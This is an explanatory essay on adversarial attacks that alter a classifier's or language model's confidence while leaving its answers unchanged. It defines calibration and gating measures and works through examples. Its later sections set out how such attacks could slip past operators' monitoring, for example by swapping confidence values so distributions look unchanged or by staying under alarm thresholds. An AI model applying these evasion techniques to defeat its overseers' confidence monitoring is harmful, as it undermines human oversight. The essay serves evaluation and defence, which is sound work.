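# Accuracy-preserving attacks on model confidence: how noticeable they are and how to measure their success

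## Confidence, calibration and the two kinds of attack

A machine-learning model that answers questions or sorts images into classes usually produces both an answer and a numerical estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, called its confidence. Most research on attacking such models concerns the answer. Someone makes a small change to the input, often too small for a person to see, and the model gets the question wrong. A less familiar kind of attack changes the confidence but leaves the answer the same. Researchers who study these attacks argue that they are harder to notice because the model's answers don't change. Testing that argument requires being precise about what people do with confidence, where the number comes from and how to score it.

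### What confidence is for

The simplest use is a confidence gate, a rule that accepts answers whose confidence is above some threshold and defers the rest to a person or another system. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly put vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) behind such gates.

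Other uses of confidence have no threshold. A team with time to act on only fifty cases out of a thousand might sort them by confidence and work from the top. A lender might use a model's estimate of risk to set the price of a loan. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) points out that borrowers default unexpectedly if the estimates are too low, and competitors offer better rates if they are too high. Sometimes a reader sees the confidence and decides how far to trust the answer. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites user studies in which people relied more on a model when it showed high confidence, and in which a handful of confidently wrong answers did lasting damage to that trust.

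Sorting cases by confidence requires only that their order be right, while pricing a loan requires the confidence values themselves to be right. A gate requires more than the right order but less than exact values, because its threshold is set for a particular distribution of confidence values and stops working if that distribution shifts. An attack can therefore ruin one use and leave another intact, which is why there are several measures of damage.

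### Where the number comes from

An image classifier's confidence is usually the largest of its class probabilities. Its last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A language model's confidence can be computed in a similar way from the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long.

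Three other confidence readings are common with language models. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. They can ask the model to write its confidence next to its answer ("B, 80%"), which Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, describe as a workaround for the closed internals of many leading models. Or they can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, though *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation because every sample is a full response.

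The choice of confidence method often depends on access to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultation, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement and 4 use stated confidence. Only 11 of the 27 work from the model's outputs alone, while the other 16 require access to its internals.

These readings can differ widely, so they should not be treated as estimates of one underlying quantity. Kim and Kang held every answer fixed across five open language models and four question-answering datasets, and changed only the text that stood before the answer when they read off its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by confidence changed as well. The experiment involved no attack, so an evaluator who reads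 confidence one way before an attack and another way after it could report a large effect that has nothing to do with the attack.

### One question, two attacks

Suppose a model answers a question with four options, A to D, and the right answer is B. Without an attack, the model picks B with confidence 0.9, and the other options share the remaining 0.1.

A misclassification attack changes the input so that the model gives a wrong answer, such as C with confidence 0.6. Anyone who compares the output with the correct answer can see the error.

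An accuracy-preserving uncertainty attack (a confidence attack, for short) changes the input, or the model itself, so that confidence moves while every answer stays the same. Here it takes B from 0.9 down to 0.5, and the other three options now share the other half. As long as none of the three overtakes B, the model still answers B, and the answer key marks it right both times. The attacker's room is limited: with four options, B can't fall below 0.25, the point at which all four tie. But 0.5 is already low enough to matter. A gate with its threshold at 0.8 would have accepted the original answer, and it now sends the question to a person who didn't need to see it. On a question that the model gets wrong, the attacker can do the reverse and raise the confidence until the gate lets the error through. (Attacks differ in whether they push confidence down, push it up, or choose the direction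 answer by answer.)

Attacks on confidence alone date to 2021, when Galil and El-Yaniv published a method that works on ordinary image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had already listed "confidence reduction" among an attacker's possible goals, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) remarked that the literature had left it unexplored. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) attacked the uncertainty estimates of one special family of models.

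### Five measures on ten answers

In a set of ten four-option questions, the first being the one above, the model gets seven right. An attacker who knows which seven lowers the model's confidence in those answers to 0.5 and sets its confidence in the three wrong answers to 0.9.

| Answers | Right or wrong | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 |
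| 6–8 | right | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 9–10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Write $n$ for the number of answers, $p_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and $c_i$ for its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Accuracy is the share of right answers:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i .$$

This is 7/10 = 0.7 both before and after the attack. The formula doesn't contain $p_i$, so no confidence attack can change the result.

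Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Before the attack, the five answers at 0.6 are perfectly calibrated (three of the five are right) and the five at 0.9 are slightly overconfident (four of the five are right). The expected calibration error, or ECE, turns this into a single number. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

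$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Before the attack, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. After it, all seven answers with confidence 0.5 are right and all three with confidence 0.9 are wrong, so the ECE rises to 0.7 × |1 − 0.5| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.9| = 0.62.

ECE needs a reasonable number of answers in each bin. If a bin holds a single answer with a confidence of 0.6, the gap is either 0.4 or 0.6, however well calibrated the model is. ECE can also be zero when confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This happens if a model gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.7 and seven of them are right.

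The Brier score avoids the bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-c_i)^2 .$$

Before the attack, each right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and the wrong one contributes 0.81, while each right answer at 0.6 contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. These add up to 2.05, so the Brier score is 2.05/10 = 0.205. After the attack it is (7 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.418. Emde and colleagues call this the top-label version because it uses only the probability of the answer the model gave. A worse Brier score can reflect worse accuracy, worse confidence or both, but a confidence attack leaves the answers unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the confidence.

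AUROC measures order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr).$$

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Before the attack, the right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count half, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21 ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. After the attack, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so AUROC is 0. For comparison with real systems, the median readout of Khanmohammadi and colleagues scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on unattacked images, depending on the model and benchmark. Kim and Kang's language models averaged 0.70 with stated confidence, and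 either 0.57 or 0.76 with token confidence, depending on the text before the answer.

Accepted error describes what gets past a gate. With a threshold $t$, it is the share of wrong answers among those the gate accepts:

$$\text{accepted error}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i>t]\,(1-c_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i>t]} .$$

With $t$ = 0.8, the gate accepts five answers before the attack, one of them wrong, for an accepted error of 0.2. After the attack it accepts three, all wrong, so the accepted error rises to 1. Galil and El-Yaniv call the accepted error selective risk and pair it with coverage, the share of answers the gate accepts, which here falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

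A cruder attack shows why the pairing matters. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.3 from each of the ten original values. ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order hasn't changed. The gate now accepts nothing, so accepted error is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. All of the harm is in the deferred questions, and an evaluator who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the attack had failed.

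### The claim to be tested

The argument that confidence attacks are the stealthier kind has three parts:

1. Accuracy monitoring does not see them.
2. Detectors of adversarial inputs miss them.
3. The damage shows only in calibration measured over many answers.

The part about accuracy follows from the formula for accuracy. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender who monitors a model's accuracy for signs of tampering and would detect an ordinary attack but not theirs. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Emde and colleagues likewise describe the attacks as "unnoticed when solely monitoring model accuracy", but that depends on operators monitoring nothing else, and they also write that operators of safety-critical systems regularly monitor calibration. They even describe an attacker who damages calibration in order to be noticed, so that the operator takes the model out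 of service.

An adversarial-input detector is a separate test that tries to tell manipulated inputs from ordinary ones. Whether detectors miss confidence attacks is an empirical question that the definition of these attacks doesn't settle. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that confidence attacks should be harder to detect because they need smaller changes. A misclassification attack has to push an input across the boundary between two answers, while a confidence attack only has to move it within its own side. They add that an input pushed just across the boundary tends to get low confidence, so a gate that rejects low-confidence answers may stop the wrong answer anyway. The argument is plausible, but they left the development of detection techniques to others. Obadinma and colleagues did run detectors on attacks against an image classifier and reported that the detectors became less reliable. This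 is weaker than finding that detectors miss the attacks, and a gentler attack may be harder to spot partly because it does less. There is also evidence that misclassification attacks can be hard to notice. In experiments by Kopetzki and colleagues, strong misclassification attacks produced wrong answers about as certain as the original right ones, and the models' own uncertainty estimates did not reliably flag them.

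One right answer at confidence 0.5 is no evidence of an attack, because a well-calibrated model gives many answers a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right. Detecting miscalibration requires many answers and their correct labels. But an attack may be noticeable without labels. In the ten-answer example, the average confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.62 and the gate accepts three answers instead of five, and an operator could see both changes without knowing which answers were right. A more careful attacker could keep the average constant by balancing increases in confidence against decreases, but the attack would do somewhat less damage.

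## Specifying the attack: what stays fixed and what moves

A confidence attack is meant to leave every answer the same, but researchers define "the same" differently, so an evaluator has to pick a definition before running anything. Under a loose definition, the attack may change many answers, and then some of the damage comes from wrong answers rather than from changed confidence.

### What counts as the same answer

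The loosest common test asks only whether overall accuracy is unchanged. Here are four questions on which a model scores 0.5 both before and after an attack:

| Question | Right answer | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | C |
| 3 | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | A | B |

Only question 1 keeps its answer. The new error on question 2 offsets the new correct answer on question 3, and the change on question 4 doesn't affect accuracy because both answers are wrong. An operator who tracked only accuracy would see no change, but anyone who compared the two sets of answers would find that three of the four differ.

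Some attacks are required only to keep accuracy high, which is a weaker condition than keeping it equal and allows some labels to change. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes one such attack, called Mirage, in which an institution trains its own model to be unsure about a chosen group of cases, so that it can turn them away while appearing cautious. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) includes a version of Mirage without the safety margin that protects the labels. The model's performance clearly fell, and an accuracy audit could easily detect the attack. Widening the margin makes the model less miscalibrated, which weakens the attack.

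A stricter test requires the model to give every item the same label it gave before the attack, whether or not that label was right. Accuracy then stays the same. This test is the natural choice for a classifier, and Obadinma and colleagues include it in their definition of the attack.

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so the evaluator has to choose whether the attack must preserve the exact text of the answer or only its meaning. A byte-by-byte comparison can check the exact text. Checking the meaning takes a person or another model, and either can make mistakes. Answers with the same meaning can also consist of different tokens, as "Paris" and "It is Paris" do, so a difference in token confidence between them may have nothing to do with the attack. When the model writes its confidence next to its answer, as in the attacks of Obadinma and Zhu, the test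 can apply only to the answer, because a successful attack changes the stated confidence.

None of these tests applies to attacks on inputs that have no right answer. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained models on images of handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The model should be unsure and reject the image, but the attack makes it confident. The attacker limits the change to the image but doesn't constrain the label, because every available label is wrong and accuracy can't fall any further. Evaluators should keep these results separate from those on inputs that have a right answer.

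### The general form and its four versions

With the label test in place, the attacker's problem is to move confidence as far as possible using a small change to the input. Write $x$ for the original input, $\tilde{x}$ for the altered one, $k$ for the label the model gives $x$, and $p_j(\tilde{x})$ for the probability the model gives class $j$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathcal{M}(\tilde{x},k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \hat{y}(\tilde{x})=k,$$

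where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change, $\hat{y}(\tilde{x})$ is the model's label for the altered input, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a function that gets smaller as confidence moves the way the attacker wants. Obadinma and colleagues define two such functions:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{under}}=p_k(\tilde{x})-\max_{j\neq k}p_j(\tilde{x}),\qquad \mathcal{M}_{\text{over}}=1-p_k(\tilde{x}).$$

The underconfidence attack closes the gap in probability between the model's answer and the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack pushes the answer's probability towards 1. Two more attacks combine these. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. The random confidence attack picks a random target between $1/K$ and 1 for each item, where $K$ is the number of classes, and raises or lowers confidence towards it.

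| Attack | Effect on right answers | Effect on wrong answers | Needs to know which answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | lowers confidence | lowers confidence | no |
| Overconfidence | raises confidence | raises confidence | no |
| Maximum miscalibration | lowers confidence | raises confidence | yes |
| Random confidence | moves it to a random target | moves it to a random target | no |

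*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that maximum miscalibration follows the same rule as Galil and El-Yaniv's original attack. It also describes the random confidence attack as weaker but stealthier, because the resulting values look more natural. That seems plausible, but it is an argument from appearance, and Obadinma and colleagues ran detectors only on the other three attacks.

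Maximum miscalibration has a known ceiling. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers is right. The attacker can push those down to $1/K$ at most, which leaves a gap of $1-1/K$ between accuracy and confidence. The wrong answers can go up to 1, for a gap of 1. The largest possible ECE is therefore

$$q\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)+(1-q)\cdot 1 = 1-\tfrac{q}{K}.$$

For the ten four-option questions in the previous section, seven of which were answered correctly, this is 1 − 0.7/4 = 0.825. The attack in that section reached 0.62.

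That attack assumed an oracle attacker, who knows which answers are right. A label-free attacker has to guess this from the model's confidence. On the same ten questions, this attacker might assume that the five answers at 0.9 are right and lower their confidence to 0.5, and assume that the five at 0.6 are wrong and raise theirs to 0.9. One guess about the first group and three about the second are mistaken. ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.30, about half of what the oracle attacker achieved, and AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.38 instead of to 0.

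The 0.38 follows from reversing the order of the confidence values, which turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. A label-free attacker therefore does the most damage to a model whose confidence was informative, and can do very little to one whose AUROC was already near 0.5. An evaluator who has the answer key can easily run the oracle version, but should report the label-free result as well, because the oracle result can overstate the threat considerably.

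Sometimes the oracle is realistic, though, because an attacker who submits their own case often knows the right answer to it. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster in a payment network. If the model wrongly classifies the account as legitimate, the fraudster can link it to trusted accounts and raise the model's confidence in its mistake. If the model correctly flags the account with 99% confidence, a mixture of links might lower that to 60%, too low for automatic action. These are the two halves of maximum miscalibration, and the fraudster only needs to know the true label of their own account.

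### What the constraint costs the attacker

In Obadinma and colleagues' procedure, the attacker proposes a small change to the input, checks the output, and keeps the change only if it improves the objective without altering the label. The attack therefore never changes a label, but when no proposal passes, the input and the model's confidence stay the same.

It is unclear how much the label constraint weakens the attack. Obadinma and colleagues built a black-box version of their attack, which sees only the model's outputs, and a white-box version, which also uses its internals. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the white-box underconfidence attack on a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) produced an ECE of 0.213, compared with 0.540 for the black-box one, even though the white-box attack has more information. They attribute this to the label constraint, because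 the steps that would move confidence most also tend to flip the label, so the attacker can't use them. The constraint can't be the full explanation, since the white-box version did slightly better than the black-box one on Caltech-101, another set of photographs (0.388 against 0.361). The two versions also ran for different lengths, with ten steps for the white-box attacks and up to a thousand for the black-box ones.

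Some defences come with a certificate, which guarantees that no change to the input below a given size can alter the predicted class. *CalCErt* (2026) points out that existing certificates deal almost exclusively with the class and don't cover confidence. An attacker who stays within the guaranteed size on a certified input is therefore sure to preserve the label and can concentrate on confidence alone.

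Graphs are at the other extreme. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments, using the features of each node and its neighbours. In the study by Dang and colleagues, the attacker adds or removes links at the target node. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker can't take arbitrarily small steps, and a single link can be enough to change the node's predicted class.

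Dang and colleagues first adapted the image attack directly to graphs. Many underconfidence attempts ended with no change to the graph, mostly on nodes where the model's confidence was around 0.55. This is expected, because at 0.55 the second most likely class can have a probability as high as 0.45, and a change that lowers the top class's probability while raising the second's soon changes the prediction.

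They also criticise the underconfidence objective because closing the gap to the runner-up doesn't necessarily make the model as unsure as possible. With four options, the gap is already zero when two of them have probability 0.5 each, although confidence could in principle fall to 0.25. Their replacement measures how far all the probabilities are from being equal. The full method also avoids links likely to flip the label, tries to recover the label when it does flip, and explores several sequences of changes at once.

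In a comparison on 100 attacks, the adapted image attack succeeded 76 times and the full method 100 times. Dang and colleagues don't define success or name the dataset behind these figures. The success count isn't very informative on its own, since changing links at random also succeeded all 100 times. The average fall in confidence is more informative. It was 0.237 for random changes, 0.285 for the adapted attack and 0.364 for the full method.

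The constraint in the paper requires the model's original prediction to stay the same, but the algorithm checks the current prediction against the true label. These are equivalent if the original prediction was correct, but if it was wrong, the check fails from the start and the algorithm begins pushing the node towards the true label. If the prediction changes to the true label, the attack breaks the constraint and raises accuracy. The check also requires the attacker to know the true label, even for a plain underconfidence attack.

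The main experiments use four citation networks (Cora, CoraML, Citeseer and PubMed), with further results on Photo, Physics, OGBN-Arxiv and Reddit. Dang and colleagues attacked a graph convolutional network after calibrating it with one of nine methods. The table gives ECE for temperature scaling, which divides the model's class scores by one fitted constant.

| Dataset | No attack | Underconfidence, adapted image attack | Underconfidence, full method | Overconfidence |
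|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.041 |

The full underconfidence attack at least roughly doubles the calibration error on all four datasets. The overconfidence attack is much less reliable than the paper suggests by calling it consistently effective. Across the four datasets and five calibration methods, ECE rose in 13 of the 20 combinations, stayed level in one and fell in six. ECE can fall because raising an underconfident model's confidence improves its calibration. In those six cases, an evaluator who measured only ECE would conclude that the attack had improved the model.

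Dang and colleagues also state a theorem about which models are most vulnerable. It assumes an ideal attacker who keeps every label and reaches the extreme on every node, so that confidence ends at exactly $1/K$ under the underconfidence attack and exactly 1 under the overconfidence attack. It also assumes an accuracy of at least $1/K$, the level of random guessing. Then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{under}}=\text{acc}-\tfrac{1}{K},\qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{over}}=\tfrac{1}{K}\bigl[(K-2)\,\text{acc}+1\bigr].$$

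Both expressions increase with accuracy when there are more than two classes, and with the number of classes when accuracy is above one half. Better models on harder tasks are therefore more vulnerable.

The underconfidence formula is right for ordinary ECE. All answers land in one bin with confidence $1/K$, so the ECE is the gap between $1/K$ and the accuracy. But the overconfidence formula can't be right, because it gives an ECE of $1-1/K$ for a model with perfect accuracy. The attack sets that model's confidence to 1 on every answer, and every answer is right, so the ECE should be 0. The proof uses a version of ECE computed separately for each class, and its count of how often class $k$ was the true class includes correct predictions of other classes. Ordinary ECE under this attack is $1-\text{acc}$, which falls as accuracy rises. This agrees with Obadinma and colleagues' remark that overconfidence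 attacks do more harm to less accurate models.

So only the underconfidence half of the theorem holds, and it describes an attacker far stronger than the real one. At an accuracy of 0.8 with three classes, the formula gives an ECE of 0.47, while the highest value that Dang and colleagues report in any setting is 0.16. The measured results also don't follow the predicted order. PubMed, with three classes, has the highest ECE after the full attack under all nine calibration methods, and Reddit, with 41 classes, has the lowest under every method tested on it. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that how easily the attacker can change a node's confidence matters more than the maximum the formula gives.

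### What to do with items whose answer changed

The procedure will change the model's answer on some items unless it rejects every step that does so. The evaluator can exclude these items, restore their original input and confidence, or count them as failed attacks.

Suppose a model gives six answers with confidence 0.9 and four with confidence 0.55, and the evaluator counts an attack as successful if the answer stays the same and confidence ends at 0.6 or below. The attack lowers confidence to 0.6 on five of the six answers that started at 0.9 and leaves the sixth unchanged. Of the four that started at 0.55, it lowers confidence to 0.4 on one and changes the other three answers.

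| Treatment of the three flipped items | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Restore the clean score | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Count them as failures | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Restoring the clean score gives the highest rate because the three items were already below 0.6 before the attack, so they count as successes even though the attack did nothing. Requiring that the attack lower the confidence fixes this, and restoring the clean score and counting the items as failures then both give 60%.

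Excluding flipped items has a subtler flaw, because the model tends to have been unsure about those items and removing them leaves an easier set. Average confidence before the attack is 0.76 on all ten items but 0.85 on the seven that remain. The attack lowers confidence on those seven to 0.61, so an evaluator who compares 0.61 with 0.76 will understate the effect. If items have to be excluded, the evaluator needs to recompute the pre-attack figures on the remaining items.

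I expect the success rate to cause the fewest problems if we divide by the total number of items and count an attack as successful only when the answer stays the same and there is a real shift in confidence.

ECE and the other measures over a whole set work best with the clean score restored, so that the set stays complete.

Whether an average covers all attempts or only the successful ones can decide which of two attacks looks better. In the comparison by Dang and colleagues, the adapted image attack lowered confidence by 0.285 on average and succeeded on 76 of 100 attempts. If that average counts the 24 failures as zero, the average drop on successful attempts was about 0.375, slightly more than the full method's 0.364. If it covers only the successes, the average drop over all 100 attempts was about 0.217, less than random changes achieved. Dang and colleagues don't specify which average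 they report, but they list a drop of 0 for another method that never succeeded, which hints that they count failures as zero.

Restoring the clean input also assumes that the attacker can see the model's answer before submitting anything. Obadinma and colleagues built underconfidence attacks against one image model and tested them on another, where ECE rose from 0.051 to between 0.104 and 0.196. The attacker had checked the labels only on the first model. In a test like this, the evaluator should keep any flipped answers in the results and report them as errors, because the second model's operator would see them too.

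## Checking which routine records would reveal the attack

Most records that operators keep on a deployed model's performance concern its answers. A confidence attack that leaves every answer the same can't change records built from answers alone. It can greatly change other records, including some that don't require knowing which answers were right, so an evaluator has to find out which records the operator keeps.

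### Records built only from answers

Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's answer to question $i$ before the attack, $\hat{y}'_i$ for its answer afterwards, and $y_i$ for the correct answer. Let $T$ be any statistic that uses only answers and correct labels. If $\hat{y}'_i=\hat{y}_i$ for every $i$, then

$$T(\hat{y}'_1,y_1,\dots,\hat{y}'_n,y_n)=T(\hat{y}_1,y_1,\dots,\hat{y}_n,y_n),$$

because both sides are the same function of the same values. The equality is exact, so collecting more answers or choosing a more sensitive statistic doesn't help.

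Accuracy is one such statistic, and so is the confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gave each answer for each correct label. F1 stays the same too, because it combines precision (the share of the model's "A" answers that are right) with recall (the share of questions with correct answer A that the model got right), and both are calculated from those counts. All these figures also stay the same within each week, hospital or customer group, as long as the grouping doesn't depend on confidence.

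The argument depends on the strict test from the previous section, which requires every item to keep its label. An attack that preserves only overall accuracy can still change the confusion matrix.

These statistics are the most common in the literature on monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic publications and 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources. In its table of metrics for model performance, 28 sources list accuracy, 16 list precision, 16 list recall and 13 list F1. Only three list a prediction confidence score, and the table has no entry for calibration error. A few of the metrics, such as log loss (listed by two sources), do use the model's probabilities. These are counts of publications, so they are only indirect evidence of what operators do.

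### Why one confidence value can't be checked

Anyone with the correct label can check a single answer but not a single confidence value, because any value strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with both a right answer and a wrong one. (Extreme values carry some evidence. A calibrated model is wrong once in a hundred answers at confidence 0.99, so one such error is mildly suspicious.)

There are therefore two ways to detect an error in confidence. An operator with many labelled answers may find that the model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.6. Someone with both the original and the altered input can detect the error from a single item, such as a photograph that the model gives 0.9 before alteration and 0.6 after, without knowing what the photograph shows. An evaluator has both copies, having made the altered one from the original, but an operator normally receives only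 the altered one.

An attack is easier to detect if the attacker changed the model instead of the input. The operator can store a set of inputs with the confidence values the model gave at installation, then rerun the inputs from time to time and compare the results. This works only if the stored inputs include the kind of case the attacker targeted. The Mirage attack, for example, makes a model unsure only about a chosen group, so rerunning inputs from other groups might not reveal it.

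### One thousand answers in four states

A model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. It has confidence 0.9 in 800 of its answers, of which 720 are right, and confidence 0.4 in the other 200, of which 80 are right. This makes it perfectly calibrated. A gate with a confidence threshold of 0.7 accepts the 800 high-confidence answers and defers the other 200 to human reviewers.

Here are three attacks on this model, none of which changes an answer:

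- **Lowering** takes every 0.9 down to 0.6 and every 0.4 down to 0.3.
- **Exchange** picks the 120 wrong answers at 0.4 and 120 of the right answers at 0.9, and swaps their confidence values.
- **Flattening** sets every confidence value to 0.8.

| State | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Share accepted | ECE | AUROC | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.75 | 10% |
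| Lowering | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0% | 0.26 | 0.75 | none accepted |
| Exchange | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.375 | 25% |
| Flattening | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 20% |

An attack that lowers confidence is easy to notice without labels, because mean confidence drops by 0.26 and the reviewers receive 1,000 cases instead of 200. Dang and colleagues write that a system under a confidence attack "appears healthy on paper", but in the same passage they describe organisations falling back on costly human reviews. Organisations have to schedule and pay for those reviews, so an underconfidence attack on a large share of the inputs would show up in the staffing figures even if nobody looked at the model.

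The exchange leaves mean confidence and the share accepted unchanged. The operator needs labels to see the damage in the table. The group at 0.9 now contains 600 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the group at 0.4 contains 200 right answers and no wrong ones. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.15 and 0.6, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Flattening leaves ECE at 0, because every answer has confidence 0.8 and 80% of them are right. But the gate now lets through all 200 errors instead of 80. The Brier score gets worse, from 0.12 to 0.16, because it penalises uninformative confidence as well as miscalibration. Flattening also doesn't require an oracle attacker, because the attacker only has to know the model's overall accuracy and push every answer's confidence to that value.

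An operator can notice lowering from mean confidence or workload, without any labels. This contradicts the third part of the stealth claim, that the damage shows only in calibration measured over many answers. Calibration would not reveal flattening either, because even over a million labelled answers it would look perfect while the error rate among accepted answers doubled.

### Watching confidence without labels

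The smallest change an operator can notice depends on how much the records ordinarily vary. Confidence on the clean inputs has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the mean over 1,000 answers varies by about $0.2/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.006$ from batch to batch. An attack that lowers confidence shifts this mean by more than forty times that amount.

To be less noticeable, an attacker could push only a few answers below the gate. The share of answers accepted varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance alone. If the operator sets an alarm at three times that, the attacker can push about 38 answers per thousand below the gate without setting it off. Real traffic varies more because some weeks bring harder questions than others, so the attacker could push more answers below the gate undetected.

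Label-free records also have the advantage of speed. Accuracy needs labels, which often arrive late: a lender may have to wait months to learn whether a customer defaults. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) classes confidence monitoring as near-real-time, while checking calibration requires periodic access to labels. An accuracy monitor can't reveal a misclassification attack during the wait either. So a confidence attack like lowering could be the more noticeable of the two until the labels arrive, unless the misclassification attack also disturbs the model's confidence. (It may well do so. Emde and colleagues point out that attacks on labels change confidence scores too.)

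Some monitors estimate accuracy before the labels arrive, most simply by using mean confidence as the estimate. This works on the clean answers, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80. After lowering, the estimate falls to 0.54, which is wrong but would make someone investigate. After the exchange, the estimate for the accepted answers is still 0.90, although only 75% of them are right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a similar problem under concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes and the model's confidence may stay high for predictions that have become wrong. The exchange causes this problem without any drift.

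A confidence histogram cannot reveal the exchange, however refined it is. The attack only moves existing values from one answer to another, so the sorted list of 1,000 values is identical before and after. The attack therefore doesn't change the mean, the spread, the share above any threshold, or the result of any test that compares this week's distribution with last week's. The earlier invariance argument applies here to confidence values instead of answers.

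But leaving the confidence distribution unchanged limits the damage. The gate still accepts 800 answers, and only 200 answers are wrong, so the accepted error can't exceed 200/800 = 25%, which the exchange reaches. An attacker who didn't preserve the distribution could lower the confidence of all 800 right answers to 0.3 and raise that of all 200 wrong ones to 0.9, for an accepted error of 100%. Mean confidence would then fall to 0.42, and the gate would accept only 200 answers.

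This exchange needs an oracle attacker, but a label-free attacker can achieve nearly the same effect. Suppose they swap the confidence of all 200 answers at 0.4 with that of 200 answers chosen at random from those at 0.9. About 120 wrong answers rise to 0.9 and about 20 fall to 0.4, so about 180 accepted answers are now wrong, an accepted error of 22.5%. This works because most of the model's low-confidence answers are wrong.

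It's less clear that a real attacker could carry out either version. The oracle needs control over 240 inputs and the label-free attacker over 400, and both have to produce particular confidence values. The algorithm of Galil and El-Yaniv handles each input separately and doesn't balance increases in confidence against decreases. On a model that is mostly right, it lowers confidence far more often than it raises it, so I expect mean confidence to fall noticeably if the attack reaches a large share of the inputs.

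Splitting the confidence record by answer could expose some balanced attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv mention an attacker who doesn't know which answers are right and raises confidence in loan approvals while lowering it in refusals. The overall mean might not change, but the mean for approvals would rise and the mean for refusals would fall. An attacker could avoid this by swapping confidence only between cases with the same answer, if there are enough suitable cases.

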